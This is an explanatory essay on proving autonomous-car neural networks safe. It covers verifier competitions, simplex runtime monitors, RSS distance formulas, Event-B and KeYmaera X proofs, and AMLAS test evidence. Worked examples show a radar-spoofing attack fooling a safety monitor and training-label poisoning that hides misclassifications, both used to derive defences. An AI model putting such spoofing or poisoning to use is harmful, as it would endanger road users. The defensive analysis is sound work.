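The wider network gives more correct answers but fewer proofs, partly because the tool ran out of time more than twice as often. The last row is more worrying, because Kaulen trained that network to withstand larger changes and it gets only 57% of ordinary images right. Bensalem and colleagues also list robustness and accuracy among the properties that can conflict. For a car, this is an antagonism between security and safety, since a network that resists more tampering may miss more pedestrians when nobody is attacking.

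The competition also included the question that the first section left open, about a network that estimates the gap from an image. A generative network draws a vehicle at a requested distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay in a narrow range around the requested distance. This is the closest any of the groups comes to a specification for the braking car's camera. Of 21 questions, α,β-CROWN proved that the requirement held in eight, found counterexamples in 12 and left one open. An error in either network may explain the counterexamples, since the first may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

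### Can anyone trust the verifier?

Unlike a counterexample, a claim of proof is hard to check, and verifiers are large programs that contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a correct one. The organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They penalised one from the winner, in a group of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

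Such traps are necessary because nobody knows the answer to most of the questions. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) points out that the competition treats a network as robust if no tool finds a counterexample. The paper proposes questions whose answers follow from a mathematical argument rather than from another verifier.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the competition's transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The researchers who set the questions had removed most images with counterexamples, and warn that this group may fail to expose false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties on other questions. Its 200 proofs may be a real advance, but the competition results can't confirm that.

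Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in the car rounds every result. If *y* is 0.00001 in exact arithmetic, rounding could make it negative on the real machine. The rounding error can also depend on the order of the additions, so the same network may give different answers on different hardware. An engineer can allow for this by proving that *y* is at least some margin, such as 0.001, that is larger than the rounding error.

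The network a tool verifies may also differ from the one people use, but a car maker would have to verify the network it ships. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a gap between the program someone specifies and the program a tool proves correct. In the competition, the object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. Another group replaces a tree of several networks with one large network, because verifiers can't handle the switch between them.

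Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to write out their proofs so that a small separate program can check them. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, makes this more urgent because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions without a penalty, which is a strong result, but an assessor would probably rather check its proofs than rely on its record.

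### Which guarantees are achievable?

In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) called it unrealistic to believe that anyone would ever verify all parts of an autonomous system. They expected more from monitoring components while they run. Six years later, participants in a seminar described by Troubitsyna and colleagues reached a similar view.

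Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that existing work can't achieve provable guarantees for these systems at all. They name three main challenges: the uncertain environments in which the systems operate, the size and complexity of the networks, and the lack of analysis methods that are both rigorous and efficient. They wrote in 2023 that robustness proofs can handle either few neurons or few changing inputs, but the VGG16 results have since weakened that objection. They also point out that many of the properties people want have no formal specification, a problem that faster computers won't solve.

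They propose statistical guarantees instead. Let *N*(*x*) be the network's answer for input *x*, *f*(*x*) the correct answer, and *O*(*x*) the probability that *x* turns up in use. The error of the network is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

*G* = Σ *O*(*x*), over all *x* with *N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Suppose 1% of a camera's images show fog, and the network is wrong on 5% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. Then *G* is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.0015. Bensalem and colleagues note that this is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in the safety standard IEC 61508. *G* covers every input the car will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. To estimate it, people only have to recognise pedestrians in a sample of images, not define what a pedestrian is.

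This is an advantage over local robustness against accidents but not against attacks, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs from *O*. If the attacker can put any of the misread images in front of the camera, the error rate during the attack is 100%, however small *G* was. The same objection applies to probabilistic versions of robustness. NNV, another tool in the competition, includes a method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a method might show that a random point in the neighbourhood keeps its label with probability 99.9%, but the attacker needs only one point from the remaining 0.1%.

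A car needs both kinds of guarantee. The safety team can use a statistical estimate to judge how often the camera will fail by chance, and the security team can use a robustness proof to learn which manipulations can't work. Neither is as strong as the proof that refinement gives for an ordinary component. Engineers can already get that stronger kind of proof for a trained network when its inputs are a few physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu.

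An incomplete proof can also have some value. The security researcher Luca Arnaboldi and his collaborators tried to verify that an AI system would disclose that it is automated, as German media law requires, however a user phrased the question. They could not prove it for every phrasing, but according to Green, the lawyers they worked with thought the analysis could still count as a best effort to comply. A safety assessor might be less willing to accept this, because an attacker would look among the phrasings without a proof.

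### What a robustness proof leaves open

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods that somebody checked. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 images a second moves 67 centimetres between images. Nearly every pixel near the edge of an object then changes by more than one brightness step, so the next image lies outside the neighbourhood of the last one. A proof for 10,000 test images would cover an image that the car records on the road only by coincidence.

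Researchers can choose neighbourhoods that correspond to physical changes, but these are still tiny. The competition includes 100 questions about an indoor robot's camera that moves or turns slightly. The winner proved 93 and refuted six. The camera moves roughly a hundredth of a millimetre, while the car moves about 67,000 times as far between images.

The car could in principle run a verifier on each new image to check whether a small change would alter the answer. With a limit of 100 seconds, it would travel two kilometres before getting the result. Simple bounds are much quicker, though they settle fewer cases. Even a positive result would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled the new image.

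A network's answers can be stable but wrong. For example, a network that reports an empty road for every image is robust at any radius. The definition rules this out by requiring the correct class for *x*₀, but a person supplied that class. If the label is wrong, the tool proves that the network repeats the mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Sometimes no label is clearly right. One person may label a man pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist. Bensalem and colleagues count such disagreements as a separate part of the error, which further training can't remove.

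A radius can also be too large. If the neighbourhood of a distant 30 mph sign includes images that anyone would read as 80, the network should change its answer for those images, and a proof of robustness would show that it doesn't.

Wrong labels are again a security concern as well as a safety one. An attacker who can alter the labels of both the training images and the images chosen for verification could produce a network that classifies wheelchair users as luggage, with a valid proof for each such image. The verifier would have worked correctly, so someone would have to check the images against their labels to find the error.

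## Can a system be proved safe around an AI component that is not?

Nobody can yet prove that a camera's neural network recognises every pedestrian, but engineers may not need that proof if a simpler system can take over before the network's mistakes cause a crash. They can model the network the way Event-B models treat an attacker, as a component that may do anything within stated limits, and try to prove that the rest of the car prevents harm.

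### The simplex architecture

The usual design for keeping a system safe around an unproven AI component is the *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to try out complicated new controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The *advanced controller*, which can be a neural network, normally runs the system and performs well but is unverified. The *baseline controller* is simple and safe, and often does little more than stop the system. A runtime monitor switches control between the two.

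*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers can have different capabilities. In a car, the advanced controller might drive through city traffic while the baseline can only brake.

The proof depends on the monitor's switching rule. The braking car from the first section can stop in time as long as 2*bd* ≥ *v*², where *d* is the gap, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate. If the monitor waits until this condition fails, it switches too late. At each check, it has to switch unless the baseline could still stop the car in time at the next check, whatever the network does in between.

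Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², and the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car could travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 25.5 metres to stop, so the monitor may leave the network in control only while the gap is more than about 27.5 metres.

With this rule, the condition holds at every check. If the monitor leaves the network in control, the gap is large enough for the condition to hold at the next check, whatever the network does. If the monitor switches, the baseline brakes, and braking preserves the condition. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights or training data, so the manufacturer can install a new network without repeating it.

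Engineers can easily work out when a braking car can still stop, but for most machines it is much harder to find the region of states from which the baseline can recover. Nesti and colleagues describe mathematical methods that give a smaller region safely inside the true one, but these suit only simple systems. The monitor could instead calculate which states the system might reach next, but this may take more computing power than a small real-time computer has. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise the recoverable region limits the switching rules they can derive. The proof fails if their estimate of the region is too large, and the monitor intervenes needlessly if it is too small.

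### A safe following distance

The calculation changes when the obstacle is another moving car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, proposed rules for this case called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No rules can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never *causes* an accident, given reasonable assumptions about what other drivers might do.

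One of the rules is not to hit anyone from behind. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The rear car responds within a time *t*, accelerates by at most *a* until then, and afterwards brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The rear car then needs a gap of

*D* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

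| Part of the formula | Movement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vt* + *at*²/2 | Rear car during the response time | 21 m |
| (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) | Rear car braking from 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
| *w*²/(2*c*) | Front car braking from 20 m/s | 25 m |

The rear car travels 81.5 metres and the front car 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 56.5 metres.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof also has to show that they can't collide earlier. The front car brakes harder, so once the cars are moving at the same speed, the front car is slower from then until both have stopped. The gap can only shrink during that time, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

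RSS combines this distance with a *proper response*. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the car may do anything during the response time, so the formula assumes the worst case, full acceleration. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) includes formal safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other.

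The proof depends on the chosen values. If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that kept the prescribed distance could hit it at about 23 km/h. Assuming that the front car can brake harder avoids this but requires larger gaps. In the extreme case, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and leave 81.5 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values.

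### A switching rule proved in Event-B

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, combined RSS with the simplex architecture. They used goal-aware RSS, an extension in which the baseline controller also has to reach a goal. In their example, a car has to stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. It gets ready to merge, changes into the next lane, changes onto the shoulder, and stops. They describe their models of the last two stages in detail.

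The main invariant for the last stage is that the remaining distance is at least *v*²/(2*b*), where *b* is now the rate of comfortable braking. This is the braking car's invariant, with distance measured to the stopping place instead of to an obstacle. The team built the model in three levels.

| Level | What the model contains | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| Whole controller | The car's position and speed after each control cycle | The car stays within the speed limit, does not pass the stopping place, and can always still stop there |
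| Modules | The advanced controller, the baseline controller and the switching rule | The switching rule preserves the invariants of the first level |
| Manoeuvres | The time the baseline spends cruising and then braking | These manoeuvres meet the requirements of the first two levels |

The team derived the switching rule while trying to complete the second-level proof. A decision to switch takes effect only in the next cycle, so the rule must cover two cycles. The advanced controller stays in control only if the car could still stop in time after accelerating fully through the current cycle and the next.

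Suppose the car approaches the stopping place at 10 m/s, with a 0.1-second cycle, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and comfortable braking of 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the two-cycle rule takes control away from the advanced controller when less than about 15.6 metres remain. If the baseline takes over with 14.5 metres left and the car still at 10 m/s, it cruises for 0.2 seconds, brakes for 2.5 seconds and stops at the stopping place.

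For the lane change, the invariant also includes a safe distance to the car ahead. The formula for this distance has no response-time term because looking two cycles ahead already allows for the delay.

The Rodin software generated the proof obligations, but Kobayashi and colleagues had to prove all of them by hand. The model needed an extension of Event-B for real numbers, which Rodin's automatic provers handle poorly. They found the refinement levels essential for keeping each proof manageable.

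Their assumptions are also restrictive. The proof assumes that a lane change always takes the same time and that all other cars travel at constant speed, so it does not cover a car ahead that brakes. The advanced controller may do anything that satisfies the first-level guards, but one of those guards is the speed limit, which a real network could exceed. The car would therefore need a separate speed limiter. The model also assumes perfect sensors, though the team suggests adding a safety margin for measurement errors.

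### From a proved envelope to a test of the network

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a neural network that receives the positions and speeds of cars on a motorway and chooses whether its car should brake, keep its speed or accelerate. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In the case study, the car ahead may brake or accelerate at any time.

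The team first proved a *control envelope*, which describes every action that is safe in a given situation and leaves the choice among them open. For a car that follows another in a single lane, their condition for accelerating is algebraically the same as the RSS distance, apart from an allowance for the length of the cars. With the numbers used above and at most a second between decisions, it gives these limits:

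| Action | Gap between the cars must exceed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Keep the present speed | 45 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² or more | 25 m |

In the model, a controller that stays within the envelope never causes a collision, however long the journey. The proof excludes starting positions from which a crash is unavoidable. KeYmaera X checked each of the team's proofs in less than two minutes.

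A technique called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the controller's inputs to its chosen action. The team used this formula in three ways. A monitor checks each action while the car is driving and brakes if the action fails the check. A *shield* instead takes the network's highest-rated action that passes. The third way is to check the network before anyone uses it, by proving the following for every possible input:

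the state satisfies the invariant ⇒ the network's action satisfies the formula

At the speeds in the table, for example, the network must never choose to accelerate when the gap is between 25 and 56.5 metres. As with the ACAS Xu networks, the inputs are physical quantities, so a tool can check this requirement. But the requirement contains squares of speeds, which many tools for neural networks do not support, so the team used their own tool, NCubeV.

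NCubeV refuted the property for both networks the team trained. It returned input regions where the network outputs an unsafe action, and the team ran simulations from a representative point in each region.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
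| Crashes when the car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The team chose the starting points from the unsafe regions, so the crash counts are not accident rates. In separate tests, the first network started from points where braking could still prevent a crash, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard. The team attributes this partly to the training simulator, in which cars ahead rarely brake like that. With either the monitor or the shield, the same network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, and its average performance score in the simulator rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

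The team trained the second network with frequent emergency braking by other cars. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, yet verification uncovered thousands of crashes from other starting points. An engineer relying on the test runs would have had good reason to think the training had worked.

The simulator was also unreliable. In 221 of the second network's cases, the simulated car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. The simulator calculates motion in steps, and the crashes under braking disappeared when the team made the steps smaller. In almost all of these 221 cases, however, the network's own action still caused a crash.

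The team also found that the networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. The networks' "brake" command lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would accelerate towards 15 when told to brake. The proof assumed that braking slows the car, so it didn't apply to these networks, and the team had to train new ones.

### Adding an attacker

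Both case studies assume that the controller receives correct measurements. *Dependability assurance of autonomous systems* (Troubitsyna, 2022) described research into which safety properties fail under which attacks as work in progress. The spoofing example below is an illustration and does not come from either case study.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the true gap is 45 metres, so the rear car should be braking. An attacker manipulates the radar signal so that the gap measures 60 metres. This is above the monitor's threshold of 56.5 metres, so the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge and the rear car accelerates. If the car ahead now brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car starts braking at 4 m/s² a second later, the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop but has only 70, so it hits the car ahead at about 35 km/h.

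The proof is about the true gap, but the monitor has only the measured one. Let *d* be the true gap, *m* the measured gap, and δ the most by which *m* can exceed *d*. The engineer can change the rule to

*m* > 56.5 + δ

The true gap *d* is at least *m* − δ, so it is more than 56.5 metres, and the original proof applies again.

This turns the safety proof into a security requirement that no attacker can lengthen the measured gap by more than δ. If the engineer sets δ to 2 metres to allow for ordinary sensor errors, the threshold is 58.5 metres, and the false reading of 60 metres still exceeds it. Setting δ to 15 metres would stop this attack, but the car would then always have to keep a measured gap of at least 71.5 metres. Keeping δ small and making the attack harder is usually better. The requirement also gives penetration testers a definite target, which is to lengthen the measured gap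 by more than δ.

Speed measurements need bounds too. If the attacker makes the front car appear to travel at 25 m/s instead of 20, the formula requires only 42.4 metres. The monitor would then accept the true gap of 45 metres, even though the attacker has not altered the distance measurement.

An authentication code alone would not meet the requirement, because the attacker in this example interferes with the radio waves before they reach the radar. Independent sensors can help. Suppose three sensors each measure the gap to within 2 metres, and an attacker can falsify one of them. If the computer always uses the middle reading, that reading is never off by more than 2 metres, because it either comes from an unfalsified sensor or lies between the readings of two unfalsified ones. The security requirement is now that no attacker can falsify two sensors at once. The system would not meet this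 requirement if all the sensors ran the same flawed software.

Using the middle reading rather than the shortest one also prevents the attacker from faking a car to make the brakes engage on a clear road. The shortest reading would only prevent the attacker from hiding a car.

Researchers have proved similar but more general results. A *safety filter* is a monitor that changes the controller's command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the idea to spoofed sensors. The filter takes the set of states the system could plausibly be in, enlarges it to allow for noise in the unspoofed sensors, and chooses a command that is safe for every state in the enlarged set. The paper proves that this keeps the system safe and reports simulations and experiments with a drone. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing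 Attacks* (2025) covers controllers that take measurements at intervals. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how much of the system's state can be inferred from the sensor readings. As in the three-sensor example, the proof needs a limit on what the attacker can falsify.

### When the monitor shares the network's mistakes

A monitor can also receive false information about the road without an attack. If it gets its list of obstacles from the same network that steers the car, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that drawing the controllers as separate boxes in a diagram does not make them independent. The safety case has to cover any sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory they share.

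Nesti and colleagues address the shared computer with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one virtual machine under a large operating system such as Linux, which gives attackers many possible weaknesses to try. The monitor, the baseline controller and the connections to the sensors and motors are in the other. An intruder who takes over the network's virtual machine should therefore be unable to alter the monitor. The monitor can also switch to the baseline controller if the network's answer arrives late. The team tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. Isolation doesn't help if the sensors supply false readings.

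*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of missed obstacles by giving the monitor its own obstacle detector. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional geometric program instead of a neural network. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. For instance, if *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the program would detect anything half a metre tall up to 40 metres away. The car would then have to drive slowly enough to stop within 40 metres.

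The monitor only has to detect that something is in the way, so it doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. But it is also conservative, because it cannot distinguish a parked car in the next lane from one in the vehicle's own lane.

### Needless braking

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this caution by letting the monitor use some of the network's outputs, which safety standards normally forbid. Their monitor uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

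They proved that the monitor may use an output without weakening the original guarantee if that output and the network's obstacle detection do not feed into each other. The monitor may not use anything that the obstacle detection depends on. For example, if an earlier processing step deleted a pedestrian from the lidar data and the monitor used the result, both the monitor and the network could miss the pedestrian.

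The team tested the design in a simulator by making the network drive as if an obstacle were not there. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Position of the obstacle | Result | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | Runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In the next lane | Runs that reached the end | 10 | 1 | 7 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both protected versions stopped and stayed there, so neither finished the route. In a separate experiment with different driving software, the monitor reported the obstacle to the planner and let it choose a new path before resorting to the brakes. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

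These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and the guarantee is narrow. It assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It also covers only failures of obstacle detection, so it does not hold if the lane boundaries are wrong. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and describe the added risk when both detectors fail as marginal.

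Their formulas do not guarantee that this added risk is small. Suppose both detectors have failed, and the wrong lanes alone cause an accident with probability 0.1 and mislead the monitor with probability 0.8. Suppose also that an undetected obstacle causes an accident with probability 0.9 if the monitor does not step in. With these invented numbers, the probability of an accident is 0.1 with Perception Simplex, about 0.75 with Synergistic Simplex, and 0.91 without a monitor.

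Both detectors could also fail for the same reason. The team's definition of independence allows the two outputs to share an earlier stage, and in their experiments one network produced both. An attacker might paint false lane markings to make the monitor place an obstacle in the wrong lane. The markings wouldn't affect the monitor in Perception Simplex, which doesn't use lanes. With a monitor that uses lanes, the car makes fewer unnecessary stops, but its safety depends on protecting the lane estimate.

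The shield that Prebet and colleagues tested reduces interventions without giving the monitor any new information. It overrides the network only as far as necessary, so the car may keep its speed when accelerating would be unsafe but braking is not yet required. The car did this in 6.3% of time steps with the shield, but never with the simpler monitor. When the car ahead braked hard, the shield and the simpler monitor achieved the same average score.

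A car can also alternate rapidly between its two controllers. If the baseline returns control as soon as the gap reaches 56.5 metres, the network may immediately close the gap again. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by switching to the baseline at 56.5 metres and back to the network only at 65. This gives a smoother ride, but the baseline stays in control for longer.

### When stopping is not safe

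A simplex architecture works only if the baseline has a safe action available. A rover can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause an accident, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The proofs leave out some of the worst situations. RSS does not guarantee the safety of a car with others on all sides, and Prebet and colleagues exclude starting positions from which no action can prevent a crash.

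One remedy is a more capable baseline. The baseline that Kobayashi and colleagues modelled drives the car to the hard shoulder, where stopping is much safer than in a traffic lane. But it has to change lanes among other cars, so the engineers must prove more and assume more about other drivers. Some designs layer several fallback controllers, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A car might first try to reach the shoulder, and brake in its lane only if it can't.

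Avoiding a collision now may leave a vehicle with no good options later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors for self-driving cars mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. Its monitor also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This could prevent a vehicle from starting down a road it cannot finish, but it does not provide a safe action if the vehicle is already stuck on one.

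If no fallback exists, the engineer has to verify the network itself before using it. Prebet and colleagues give this as one reason to verify a network, but both of theirs failed verification, even though the networks took positions and speeds as inputs rather than camera images.

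## What evidence is accepted for AI components where proof stops?

A network that processes camera images has no formal specification to verify, so a manufacturer has to support its safety case mainly with tests. The tests need a measurable target that is more specific than "detect pedestrians", such as reporting each pedestrian within 40 metres in at least 95% of images, in daylight and in rain up to a stated intensity.

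### How a road requirement becomes a number

In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found little work on systematically deriving such targets from whole-vehicle requirements. They consider a full specification impractical and a partial one a workable substitute. Hawkins (2025) derives one for stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He wrote the guide for BSI, the British standards body, to show engineers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles.

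The safety team starts with how many missed signs it can accept per 1,000 miles and how many signs a car passes over that distance. Suppose it accepts one miss in 100,000 miles and a car passes a stop sign every 20 miles. The car then passes 5,000 signs for each permitted miss, so the probability of missing any one sign must be at most 0.0002.

Next, the team works out how soon the network must recognise the sign. At 20 m/s, a car braking comfortably at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If the sign first appears in the camera's images at 80 metres, the network has 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to recognise it. A camera taking 30 images a second gives it 45 attempts.

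Hawkins arrives at two requirements of this kind:

- The network detects stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of a sign.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and also requires the network to report a non-existent stop sign in less than 1% of images. At 30 images a second, even 1% would mean 18 false signs a minute, so the car can't act on single images. Suppose it brakes only when the network reports a sign in at least 30 of the 45 images. If the network misses a real sign in each image independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that the car won't brake for it is below one in a billion.

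However, the misses are not independent, because a branch that hides half the sign probably hides it in most of the 45 images. A network that recognises 19 signs in every image and the twentieth in none also averages 95%, yet it misses signs 250 times as often as the team can accept. The 95% therefore has to apply to each sign rather than to the average over all signs.

The engineers then translate the requirements into a measure they can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well the boxes it draws fit the signs. The score must stay at or above 0.90 as rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign vary within set limits.

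One score for three requirements can hide a failure in one of them, so Hawkins expects the team to justify the threshold. Position is the hardest to check this way, because the score reflects sideways errors much more than errors in distance. If the network draws the box for a 75-centimetre sign 1.2 metres to one side, the drawn and true boxes do not overlap, and the score falls. But if it misjudges the distance by 1.2 metres at 80 metres, the sign's apparent width differs by only 1.5% and the boxes overlap almost perfectly, so the team would have to test distance separately.

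The score also depends on the labels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Stop signs are easier to label than web pages, but pedestrians may not be. A high detection rate doesn't guarantee safety either. If two networks each miss five pedestrians in a hundred, one may miss people 70 metres away while the other misses children just in front of the car.

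### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues call their method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers build a safety case for the network while they develop it, using a template argument for each stage.

| Stage | What the engineers argue | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component will meet the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers gave it, in a stated environment | Descriptions of the vehicle, the component and the environment |
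| 2. Requirements | The measurable targets capture those safety requirements | Expert review, or simulations in which a component just meets the targets |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | A log of how the team produced the data, and checks on each property |
| 4. Learning | The type of network and the way the team trained it are suitable | A log of design decisions, and results on internal test data |
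| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on data that its developers have not seen | Test results, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them in the vehicle, and someone will notice if conditions change | Tests on the real hardware, a list of assumptions, and monitoring |

The first stage assumes that the vehicle's designers identified the right requirements, and the rest of the argument can't correct them if they are wrong. The third stage is laborious. In Hawkins's example, the car will drive in Britain, but the data are about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign on German roads. The team removes signs that Britain does not use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and adds synthetic rain, fog and glare where real examples are scarce.

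Hawkins also requires images for every feasible combination of conditions. His list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 kinds of sign in every combination would take about 74,000 images. Some combinations are impossible, but a team still cannot collect the rest by driving around, so part of the evidence concerns artificial weather.

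In the fourth stage, the team starts from a network already used in a self-driving truck, reasoning that trucks and cars see similar scenes. It then trains many candidates, tests them all on the same internal data and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The chosen network's score probably overstates its performance, because with many candidates some will do well by luck. This is one reason different people must collect the data for the fifth stage.

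Those people look for failures by adding fog, low light and half-hidden signs, alone and in combination. In Hawkins's example, the chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. That haze level is useful only once someone has established what thickness of real fog it corresponds to and whether drivers will meet thicker fog. If they will, the designers may have to forbid the system from operating in it.

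The car's computer may store the network's numbers less precisely than the computer used for development, so in the final stage the engineers run the verification tests again on the car's hardware.

Engineers have used AMLAS for a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alarm and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues regard these uses as some evidence that the method can be applied, and list open problems, including how to set precise targets and how to justify the choice of data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins add that AMLAS specifies what to demonstrate but gives no detailed technique for writing the requirements. The method was designed mainly for networks trained on labelled examples and then left unchanged.

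### How much testing is enough?

If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is ln 20, or about 3. So after 3/*p* trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, because a component with a failure rate of *p* or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

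To show that the car misses fewer than one stop sign in 5,000, the team needs 15,000 signs without a miss, or 300,000 miles of driving. The image collection is far too small for this. Spread evenly, its 52,000 images would give about 1,200 per kind of sign, and Hawkins sets aside a fifth of those images for internal testing. About 240 stop signs without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below 1.2%, and only if each image showed a different sign.

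Safety targets for whole functions can be much stricter. For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, which aircraft designers use for catastrophic failures, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million cars driven for an hour a day would take more than eight years to reach that total, and their owners would be exposed to any failures during the test. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining also restarts the count, because the earlier hours were recorded with the old network.

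A second safeguard reduces the amount of testing needed. If an independent obstacle detector misses only one in 10,000 of the network's errors, the network itself can be allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours. Supporting that failure rate takes 300,000 hours of testing, or 300 hours in each of 1,000 cars. The detector needs 30,000 trials of its own. This works only if the situations in which the network fails are no harder than usual for the detector, and thick fog may well cause both to fail.

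Testers also have to correct for the mix of conditions they choose. The camera network from the earlier fog example is wrong on about 0.15% of images when 1% of them show fog, and would be wrong on about 2.6% if half the verification images showed fog. Neither figure is misleading as long as the safety case reports results for each condition. But to support an error rate below 1% in each of the 1,728 combinations, the team needs 300 error-free images of each, or more than half a million in total.

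This arithmetic does not apply to an attacker, who does not choose situations at random from normal driving. Attempted attacks can't serve as the trials either, because they are not independent repetitions with a fixed probability of success. An attacker learns from each attempt, the next attacker may have a better method, and anyone can print a sticker once somebody finds one that works. So 3,000 failed attempts do not show that an attacker's chance of success is at most one in 1,000.

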